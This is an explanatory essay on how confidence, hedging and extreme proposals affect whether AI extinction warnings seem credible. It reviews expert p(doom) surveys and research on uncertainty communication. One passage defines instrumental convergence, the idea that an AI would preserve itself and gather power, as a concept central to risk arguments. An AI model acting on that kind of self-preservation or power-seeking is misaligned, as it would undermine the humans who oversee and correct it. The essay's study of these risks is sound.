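# How confidence, hedging and drastic proposals affect whether AI risk warnings seem credible or fringe

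## Expert warnings about AI and what counts as fringe

Some AI researchers warn that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from people. They usually mean superintelligent systems, which would be far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The warning reached a wide public in 2023, when a TIME op-ed called for a shutdown of AI development and many leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

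Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known people warning about AI, puts it below 1%. Field's (2025) survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, starts from this gap.

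A newspaper reader who comes across both figures cannot settle the matter by checking the argument, because it concerns machines that nobody has built and depends on technical questions on which specialists disagree. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), no scientific method can determine the odds. So the reader judges the speakers instead, partly by how sure they sound and partly by how drastic their proposals are. Either cue can make a speaker look like a crank without making the message less persuasive, but these cues don't show whether the speaker is right.

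### Confidence, hedging and the size of the demand

Expressed confidence is how probable or certain a speaker says a claim is, regardless of how self-assured they sound. A person can mumble that the risk is 95% or say firmly that it is 5%.

Hedging means marking a claim as uncertain. A speaker can hedge with a single word ("may"), a stated limitation ("we have no data on systems of this kind") or a numerical range. Giving a low probability is not the same as hedging. "The risk is 10%" contains no hedge, while "somewhere between 60% and 99%, and I could be badly wrong" is heavily hedged but still alarming.

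Proposal extremity is how far an audience thinks a proposed measure departs from current policy in cost, coercion and precedent. The same licensing scheme may look routine to a drug regulator and outrageous to a software engineer.

Confidence and extremity can vary independently, as two invented speakers show. The first says, "I put the risk of extinction at about 10%, and governments should ban the training of larger models now." The second says, "I am 95% sure this kills us, and companies should have to publish annual safety reports." The first speaker is less confident but demands far more. That demand is coherent, since a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying could justify a great deal. If anything, the second speaker's position is odder, because the remedy looks far too small for the stated danger. In real debates, high confidence and drastic demands tend to appear together, which makes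 it hard to tell which of them an audience is reacting to.

People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, as Axios explains, and others mean something broader. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore be making different claims, and a gap between their figures may overstate how much they disagree.

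### Trust in a speaker, and the further judgement "fringe"

Researchers divide trust in scientists into parts. In *There is not one public*, Bhatti and Wald (2026) use three: competence (expertise, qualifications), integrity (honesty, openness) and goodwill (having the listener's interests at heart), which other researchers call benevolence. Some researchers measure openness separately. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) found that perceptions of these qualities in scientists differ a good deal between countries.

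Bhatti and Wald sorted 927 Americans into five groups by how they saw scientists working on extreme heat and on a disease linked to food. All five groups, from the "Enthusiasts" to the "Estranged", rated scientists' competence above both their integrity and their goodwill. Neither topic was close to AI, but if the finding carries over, people will initially trust the knowledge of a scientist who warns of extinction more than the scientist's honesty or good intentions.

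Fringe perception differs from all of these parts. It is an audience's judgement that a speaker stands outside the range of experts worth hearing, and it depends on what the audience believes about the other experts. A listener may find a researcher brilliant, honest and kind and still conclude that she is alone in her views. The same listener may distrust a company spokesman whose position is orthodox. A questionnaire on trust would not show that the listener sees the researcher as fringe but not the spokesman.

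A view that seems fringe is different from an expert minority view, which a substantial share of experts hold but most do not. An audience can mistake an expert minority for a handful of eccentrics, or the reverse, and the only way to catch the mistake is to find out what the experts think.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

The most useful evidence comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. Each respondent who reached the extinction question got one of three versions at random. The table combines the figures in that report with the shares in the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

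| What is the probability that… | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

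The 5% median means that the researcher in the middle of the range gives extinction a one-in-twenty chance, though people often misread it as the share of researchers who expect extinction. The mean is much higher because a minority gives very high numbers. That minority seems to have grown. On a related question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the share who put the chance at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

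Against this background a speaker who says 10% is ordinary. Nearly half of the respondents said as much or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathers the main criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and he objected that some told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will be built. The question on "extremely bad" outcomes includes that assumption, but the three extinction questions in the table do not. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has had funding from backers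 of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk, which in the terms used above raises doubts about integrity rather than competence.

Only 15% of the people contacted for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) responded. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would not respond, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average. Their lower response rate seems to have made little difference to the results. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations and a somewhat lower 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field.

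Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers the charge of self-selection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because it brought up extinction. Her best argument is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are unlikely to have joined out of zeal. This is good evidence that self-selection didn't distort the median, but weaker evidence about the top of the range, where a few dozen eager safety researchers could noticeably change the results.

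The charge of guesswork is harder to answer, and Grace and colleagues largely concede it. Their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The table also gives reason to doubt the estimates. The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher numbers than the group asked about extinction from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates lowered their estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude after seeing the odds of familiar unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is plausible, but it does not show that 5% is accurate.

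The survey is weak evidence about the danger but much better evidence about what AI researchers are prepared to say, which is enough to judge whether a speaker is out of line with them.

Other surveys give lower or less definite figures. Grace and colleagues list several, including a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes. In a study by Karger and colleagues, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The questions in the Karger study were narrower because they covered only extinction and set a deadline.

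Field asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with various statements, rather than asking them for probabilities. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, though debate between "doomers" and sceptics tends to hide the fact that someone can hold both. The sample is small, the response rate was about 10%, and about one in eleven respondents worked on AI safety.

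The numbers from AI Impacts are now three years old. The group ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote her reply to critics in October 2025. Opinion in the field can change quickly. The date by which researchers gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task was thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, though their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed.

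What counts as extreme also depends on the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a talk at Harvard. Before the event, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with the 16.2% that AI researchers had given to a very similar question. The gap is unsurprising, since the audience had chosen to attend and was surveyed more than two years after the researchers. But a speaker who said 50% would have sounded moderate to that audience, very pessimistic at an AI conference and absurd to a panel of superforecasters.

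### How many experts would say 90%?

The most confident warners put the risk above 90%. How unusual that is can be worked out roughly from the published averages. For the first question in the table the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 23 percentage points. An answer of 90% lies 73.8 points above the mean. A standard result in statistics (the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality) limits the share of answers that can lie so far out, whatever the shape of the distribution:

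23² / (23² + 73.8²) ≈ 0.09

So at most about 9% of respondents can have given an answer of 90% or more. The true share is almost certainly far smaller, because it could be that high only if all the other respondents gave the same answer, about 9%. A more realistic estimate, using a smooth curve (a beta distribution) with the same mean and spread, is that about 1% of respondents answered above 90%. The same method gives about 2% for the question about loss of control.

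The curve fits the survey acceptably. Its median is between 4% and 5%, close to the observed 5%. But it puts only 39% of people at 10% or more, compared with 47% in the survey, presumably because many respondents chose the round number 10%. If respondents also clustered at 95% or 99%, the real share would be above the estimate. A fair guess is one or two in a hundred, though several in a hundred is possible.

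A speaker who puts the risk from AI at 95% is in a very different position from one who says 10%, or even 50%. A sizable minority of experts give estimates of 50% or higher. Few go above 90%, though among thousands of researchers that is still dozens of people.

### Perceived markers and valid ones

Listeners who hear "95%" and "shut it all down" and conclude that the speaker is fringe are using a perceived marker, a cue that changes how they judge a speaker. A valid marker is a cue that correlates with being right. A perceived marker may or may not also be valid. For example, an engineer who says that a bridge is certain to fail and must close today sounds more extreme than a colleague who recommends another inspection, but the first engineer may still be right.

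The size of a remedy is especially poor evidence about the size of a danger, because it mostly reflects what the speaker thinks the danger would justify and how much the speaker minds cost and coercion. High confidence is a little more informative. A person who claims 95% contradicts nearly every colleague in the survey, which is a real but limited reason for doubt. The respondents disagreed with each other so much that most of them must be far from the truth, and many may not have examined the argument. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather power, which is central to the case for alarm. People who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it could equally be that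 worried people are more likely to read the literature.

The proper test of stated confidence is calibration, the match between how sure people say they are and how often they turn out to be right. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody to check them, but forecasts on related questions can. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked at forecasters of whom three-quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance. Their median forecast for 2025 was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research and development. Many listeners would call this group alarmist, yet it had a sound view of where the technology was going over one year. That is some reason to hear them out, though predicting a benchmark score is very different from predicting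 what a superintelligent system would do.

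## What admitting uncertainty does to trust in scientists

An honest warning about extinction from AI has to admit a great deal of doubt, and a scientist may reasonably wonder whether admitting it will make people trust them less. Listeners might take the doubt as a sign of ignorance, because people tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge when they have nothing better to go on, but they might also take it as a sign of honesty. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on this, many of them about health, climate or official statistics, and have usually found that admitting uncertainty makes little difference to how much people trust the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 such studies and found no overall effect on trust. Twenty-three of the 28 had null results.

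One kind of hedge can raise trust and another lower it even when the average effect is near zero. Results also depend on whether researchers ask about the figure or the person who gave it, since a hedge often lowers trust in the figure without lowering trust in the person.

### Kinds of uncertainty

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and covers before anyone looks. The chance that it shows heads is one half. This doubt about the fact itself is direct uncertainty. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, and "one half" could be wrong. This doubt about the evidence behind a claim is indirect uncertainty, and people can rarely put a figure on it.

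Uncertainty can also come from ignorance, which more knowledge would remove, or from chance, which it would not. We can find out how a covered coin landed by lifting the hand over it, but we can't know the result of the next flip in advance.

A warning about AI can include both direct and indirect uncertainty. Putting the chance of a catastrophe at "about 10%" expresses direct uncertainty about whether it will happen. Adding that nobody has a reliable way of arriving at that 10% expresses indirect uncertainty, and is a much larger admission.

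In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sort messages by the reason the speaker gives for the doubt. Technical uncertainty is a range, an error margin or a probability. A bare "10%" therefore counts, even if the speaker says it confidently. Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or findings, and scientific uncertainty is the possibility that later research may overturn any result. Across 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants, most of the harm came from messages about disagreement. Ranges and probabilities did no harm on average in any of the studies.

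### Ranges and verbal caveats

The most thorough comparison of numbers with words comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, who ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some participants read only that. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number and the writers of the report, with these average scores on seven-point scales:

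| Version of the text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the range, but it did not significantly lower their trust in the number, and it did not lower their trust in the writers. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

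The loss of trust in the writers did not recur in the later experiments. In the second, which used only the unemployment figure, the same caveat again lowered trust in the number but not in the source. In the third and fourth, participants read the hedges in news articles and were asked how much they trusted the civil servants responsible for the figures. No hedge lowered that trust compared with the plain version. The fourth experiment was about migration, which divides the British public. People hostile to immigration trusted the statistics less overall, but they reacted to the hedges the same way as everyone else.

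Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments and found that the verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered them by 0.15 and a negligible 0.03. An effect of 0.21 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the plain text would trust the source more than a randomly chosen reader of the caveat about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

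The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website. Some of its 1,531 readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, others saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others saw the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Trust in the figure and in the statisticians stayed the same. This suggests that giving a range does little harm to trust, but the experiment did not test the explicit caveat, which had lowered trust more than the range did in the pooled online results.

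The most likely reason that words do worse than numbers is that a vague caveat leaves readers to imagine the size of the error. The range in the unemployment text was less than 5% either way, but someone who reads only "somewhat higher or lower" may suppose it is much larger. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment, saying "slightly" rather than "a lot" made little difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People may also dislike uncertainty that nobody has measured.

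*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in twelve countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some saw this figure alone, while others saw it with a range of 10% to 34% or with a verbal caveat. The caveat lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The range's effect, 0.06 points, was indistinguishable from zero even in a sample this large. Both hedges slightly lowered trust in the number itself.

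Their second study, of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, is more relevant to AI because half the participants read a forecast that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Some versions included a range of 371 to 1,081. Neither the range nor a verbal caveat changed trust in the source, whether the figure described the past week or the next one. But Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted scientists in general less after seeing predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number.

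Vaguer statements than these can do more harm. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment in Spain that used messages about an invented flu outbreak and a vaccine against it, attributed to the director of the Ministry of Health. Participants trusted the ministry less when the message was uncertain, and adding that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks did not help.

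### Stated limitations and admitted mistakes

Scientists often hedge by stating the limitations of their evidence. In a 2008 experiment by Jensen, which Gretton and Mastroianni summarise, college students read news articles about cancer research with many or few stated limitations. When the scientist who had done the research stated the limitations, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and did not rate the scientist as less expert. When researchers repeated the study with people in shopping malls, hedging still raised the journalist's credibility, but not the scientist's.

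In 2021, Steijaert, Schaap and van Riet agreed with Jensen. They found that communicating uncertainty increased trust in scientists and willingness to donate, because people were less inclined to suspect the communicator of bias. Hedging could plausibly help people who warn about AI in the same way, since listeners suspect them of having an agenda.

But a hedge can go so far that it withdraws the claim. Gretton and Mastroianni report a German study in which a scientist estimated the rate of long COVID at 13%, then added that this result was "of limited significance". People trusted him less than a scientist who did not hedge, but rated his competence, integrity and goodwill no differently. Perhaps they took "trust" to mean relying on his estimate, which his caveat suggested they shouldn't do.

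*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested how people judge a scientist who admits he may have been wrong. Participants read an interview in which a fictional psychologist, Dr. Romberg, looks back on one of his own studies. In one version, he says he now doubts the findings because the study had weaknesses. In the other, he says the study had none and the findings are probably right. The 337 participants in the first experiment rated the self-critical Romberg higher on integrity and goodwill, and no lower on expertise. In the survey by Bhatti and Wald, Americans already rated scientists higher on competence than on integrity or goodwill, so self-criticism seems to help on the traits where scientists have most to gain.

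Humility may raise trust less than it appears to. In a second experiment, denying any weakness lowered people's ratings of Romberg more than admitting one raised them. Dries and colleagues found the same ambiguity throughout the research they reviewed, because the comparison message claimed certainty in some studies and didn't mention uncertainty in others. A speaker may lose no trust by stating a warning without mentioning uncertainty, but probably loses some by insisting that he can't be mistaken.

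### Single words

Words such as "may", "might" and "could" are the easiest hedges to add, and usually the least noticeable. Van der Bles and colleagues found that putting "estimated" or "around" before a number did not reduce trust. But it also did not make the number seem any less certain, so readers missed the uncertainty that an honest speaker would want them to know about.

Durik and colleagues reported in 2008 that colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave people a worse impression of a communicator, while professional ones such as "may" did not. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, the colloquial hedges had this effect only on participants who scored low on scientific reasoning. They also list several studies, on topics including cancer, vaccines and masks, in which small hedging words had no effect on trust in the source.

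*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that hedging made scientific claims seem slightly less credible. In the experiment, 432 people rated one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Some were flat statements ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), and others included "might" or "the study suggests". The hedged sentences scored 0.14 points lower for credibility on a five-point scale, though that estimate also includes a hundred sets of ratings from two chatbots. "AI might cause human extinction" probably sounds a little less credible than "AI will cause human extinction" to someone with no view on the matter, but we can infer very little from this about what that person thinks of the speaker.

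### Disagreement among experts

Telling an audience that experts disagree is riskier. Gustafson and Rice found seventeen studies in which this had a negative effect and none in which it had a positive one. For example, when researchers showed people conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer, trust in scientists fell. It fell further when researchers disagreed or findings conflicted than when one source changed its advice.

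Gustafson and Rice offer several explanations. People seem to dislike conflict more than vagueness. They also form judgements by roughly averaging what experts say, so each dissenter pulls the average away from the claim. And disagreement is the only kind of uncertainty that gives listeners direct evidence for the other side. Listeners who see a range around an estimate learn that it is imprecise, but those who hear that experts disagree learn that somebody qualified thinks the claim is wrong, and can reasonably believe it less.

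Admitting uncertainty lowers belief in a claim more than it lowers trust in the scientists making it. In most of the seventeen studies, people believed the claim less or thought scientists were less sure of it. Only about four studies recorded a loss of credibility for the message or its source. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found a similar result across 43 articles. Disagreement slightly worsened attitudes (by 0.12 standard deviations) but had no reliable effect on credibility, and the pattern was the same for ranges and other technical uncertainty. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations.

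In a 2014 study, Aklin and Urpelainen told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion to them.

Someone who gives a very high probability of extinction can easily quote a range or mention a limitation, but to give a full account, they also have to say that most AI researchers give much lower figures. The research suggests that disclosing this will weaken belief in the warning more than trust in the person giving it.

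### What the audience already believes

In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) suspected that the many null results came from combining people who react in opposite ways. They asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each participant then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, with or without a statement that the evidence was uncertain. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,001 people, using claims that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent in the United States since 1900.

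When the message contained no uncertainty, people trusted the source much more if the evidence agreed with what they already thought. Admitting uncertainty roughly halved this tendency in the vaccine experiment and almost removed it in the hurricane experiment. It made people who disliked the evidence trust the source more, and people who welcomed the evidence trust the source less. In the hurricane experiment this held for both claims, so it was not limited to climate sceptics. Dries and colleagues propose that a hedge moves the evidence closer to the views of people who doubt it and further from the views of people who accept it.

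The earlier migration experiment showed no such pattern. Dries and colleagues think this is because its figures were too uncontroversial. Consistent with this, prior attitudes made little difference to trust in that experiment.

If the finding carries over to AI, hedging a warning will make sceptics trust its source more and people who are already alarmed trust it less. Hedging should make little difference to people with no firm opinion. In the hurricane experiment, though, people who read that hurricanes had become more frequent were less likely to believe it when the message was hedged, whatever they had thought beforehand. This included the sceptics, even though hedging made them trust the source more.

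In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues rewrote persuasive texts about vaccines and nuclear power to include risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Readers trusted the balanced text about vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and the balanced text about nuclear power more. On both subjects, people with negative or neutral views found the balanced text more trustworthy. Yet the persuasive text on nuclear power won more support for nuclear power, even though readers trusted it less. The balanced texts differed from the originals in several ways, so the admission of uncertainty may not have caused these effects.

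Tolerance for doubt also varies from person to person. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, suggest that among knowledgeable audiences, trust may depend on whether scientists express about as much uncertainty as the audience will tolerate. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that expressing uncertainty makes science posts spread less online.

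### When the evidence changes

Most of these experiments measure trust minutes after a single message. The better argument for hedging is that it protects trust later, if the speaker turns out to be wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think health authorities lost trust during the pandemic because they overstated their confidence and the evidence then shifted.

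Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust. In November 2020, before the effectiveness of the first COVID-19 vaccines was widely known, they asked 328 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One version began "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective". The other said it was "between 50% and 70%" effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and added that there might be things about the vaccine that nobody knew yet. At this stage the two groups trusted the speaker equally. Both groups were then told that the most reliable research had found the vaccine to be closer to 40% effective.

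Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident announcement. The same was true of their intention to get vaccinated. Hedging had done no harm at first, and it later made both declines smaller.

The comparison slightly favors the speaker who hedged. An answer of 40% is twenty points below the confident speaker's 60% but only ten points below the bottom of the other's range, so the hedging speaker was also less wrong. The confident speaker had also promised that restrictions would end, while the other only hoped they would. People may have judged the confident speaker for the broken promise as much as for the missing range.

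In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read an invented statement from a public health authority saying that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the findings changed, the authority lost less trust if it had acknowledged uncertainty at the start.

In most of the forecaster studies that Batteux and colleagues review, forecasters who expressed uncertainty kept more trust after a bad or unexpected outcome. After a terrorist attack, people found such forecasters more credible and blamed them less. After a wrong financial forecast, investors lost more trust in a forecaster who had acknowledged no uncertainty. But in a study of geological forecasts, researchers found no difference in how much credibility certain and uncertain forecasters lost after an unlikely event.

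For someone warning about AI, this protection matters most for predictions that will soon be tested. A speaker who says flatly that a dangerous system will exist by a particular year runs the same risk as the official who promised 60%. Forecasting that AI will eventually kill everyone doesn't carry that risk, because a year passing without it happening doesn't refute the forecast, though listeners may still lose patience.

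### From statistics to forecasts of extinction

Most of the evidence in favour of ranges concerns quantities that institutions measure. Unemployment has an agreed definition, statisticians estimate it every month, and the margin of error follows from how they collect the data. The readers on the BBC website already thought well of those statisticians, rating their competence 5.44 out of seven. Extinction caused by AI would be a single event with no precedent, and there is no agreed method for estimating its probability. The person offering a figure is often someone the audience has never heard of.

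That difference in standing may change how people react to a range. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study of the side effects of an acne medicine in which ranges made the messenger less credible than single figures did. A narrow range didn't hurt a local doctor's credibility, but it did hurt a drug company's. An AI researcher who also runs or advises an AI company might lose credibility in the same way.

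Honest ranges for AI are also far wider than the ones in these experiments. Van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of their unemployment range without much effect, but doubling a margin of about 5% still leaves a fairly precise number. A listener learns much less from "somewhere between 1% and 60%", and may hear it as an admission that the speaker has no idea.

A range does not convey doubt about the method that produced it. In a 2019 study by Howe and colleagues, with a representative sample of 1,174 people, giving a range made climate predictions more credible. Gustafson and Rice record that this benefit disappeared when the message also mentioned unknowns that the range did not cover. People seem to respond better to uncertainty when it has stated limits. Experiments cited by Kerr and colleagues also show that people trust a claim less when its author says it rests on low-quality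 research than when the author says nothing about quality. A scientist who gives a probability of extinction and explains candidly where it came from has to admit both that it leaves out some unknowns and that the evidence for it is weak.

The closest parallels to AI risk warnings gave different results. A 2018 study by Nakayachi and colleagues found that people trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk came with an explanation of its limitations. In the Spanish experiment on an invented flu outbreak, people trusted the ministry less when its message was uncertain. The flu experiment is the nearer match to AI because the strain was new and the vaccine untried, whereas earthquakes are familiar and seismology is an established field. But the ministry's hedges were vague, and a government ministry is not in quite the same position as an independent researcher.

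Most of the studies that Dries and colleagues pooled also used invented situations without a real communicator. A well-known scientist has a reputation, a record of past statements, and critics who will quote her hedges against her. The main experiments measured trust, credibility and belief, not whether the communicator seemed fringe. An AI researcher who adds "I could be badly wrong" to an estimate of 95% might keep her listeners' trust and still seem fringe to them, because her estimate is still far from those of her colleagues.

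## When confidence makes a speaker more believable, and when less

Listeners who can't check a claim tend to treat the speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. The implicit reasoning is that speakers usually have some idea how much they know and report it honestly, so a confident speaker probably knows more than an unsure one and deserves more weight.

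The argument is reasonable but limited. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that confidence and accuracy often go together, though the link can be weak or absent. It can fail even when speakers aren't lying. Van der Weele and Schwardmann, in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, describe an experiment in which people who could profit from persuading others talked themselves into greater confidence, which made them more persuasive. Anyone who argues about AI for a living, on either side, has a similar incentive.

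### Preference for the bolder adviser

Price and Stone (2004) named the heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were about right, while the other's were too extreme. For a stock with a 65% chance of rising, the moderate adviser might say 65% and the extreme one 80%. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser, whose confidence made him seem more knowledgeable.

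The students may have had a good reason to favor the extreme adviser. According to Sah and colleagues, both advisers always predicted the same direction, and both were right on 18 of 24 forecasts. The extreme adviser's probability was closer to the outcome on those 18 and further from it on the other six. A student who judged one stock at a time would therefore have seen him do better three times out of four, even though his probabilities were worse over the whole set.

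### When listeners can find out who was right

Sah and colleagues separated confidence from accuracy by asking 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then named a ten-pound range and gave a confidence level, and participants could revise their guess. Advisers averaged either 95% or 30% confidence, and they were either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time.

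Confidence made no overall difference to how credible the advisers seemed. Confident advisers scored higher than unconfident ones when they were right (4.00 versus 3.67 on a five-point scale), but lower when they were wrong (2.23 versus 2.84).

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate their adviser was. Some were told for free after each photograph, some were never told, and others could spend one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. Participants were earning these tickets towards a $100 prize, and even a perfect guess earned only two. The table shows how far participants moved, on average, from their own first guess towards the adviser's estimate.

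| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% of the way | 63% of the way |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

When people got no feedback, they moved about 50% further towards the confident adviser's advice than towards the less confident adviser's, whether or not the advice was good. When feedback was free, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

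Participants followed the advice of untested, confident advisers almost completely, but were more cautious when rating their credibility. Without feedback, confident advisers scored 3.54 for credibility and unconfident ones 3.20, while a confident adviser whom participants had seen get everything right scored 4.41. A speaker's confidence can therefore lead people to follow advice even when they still have doubts about the speaker.

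Confidence also discouraged people from checking the advice. When people had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confident advisers were twice as persuasive as unconfident ones among people who never bought feedback, but equally persuasive among those who did, although people who choose to check may differ in other ways from people who don't. Checking what an AI researcher predicted ten years ago takes much more effort than buying feedback did in the experiment, so most of the public will probably never do it.

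### Confident and caught in an error

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested how a mistake affects a confident witness's credibility. According to The Psychologist's description of the study, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

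The confident witness's mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that he could be sure and wrong, which made his certainty about the accident less convincing. A mistake could do little to damage the credibility of the hesitant witness, who had not claimed much.

In two follow-up experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, participants chose between opposing witnesses. They favoured the better calibrated witness, whose confidence matched her accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. On this view, people presume that confidence is justified until they learn something about the speaker's calibration, and then rely on that instead. The ability to judge speakers by their calibration seems to come with age. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children of five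 and six did not.

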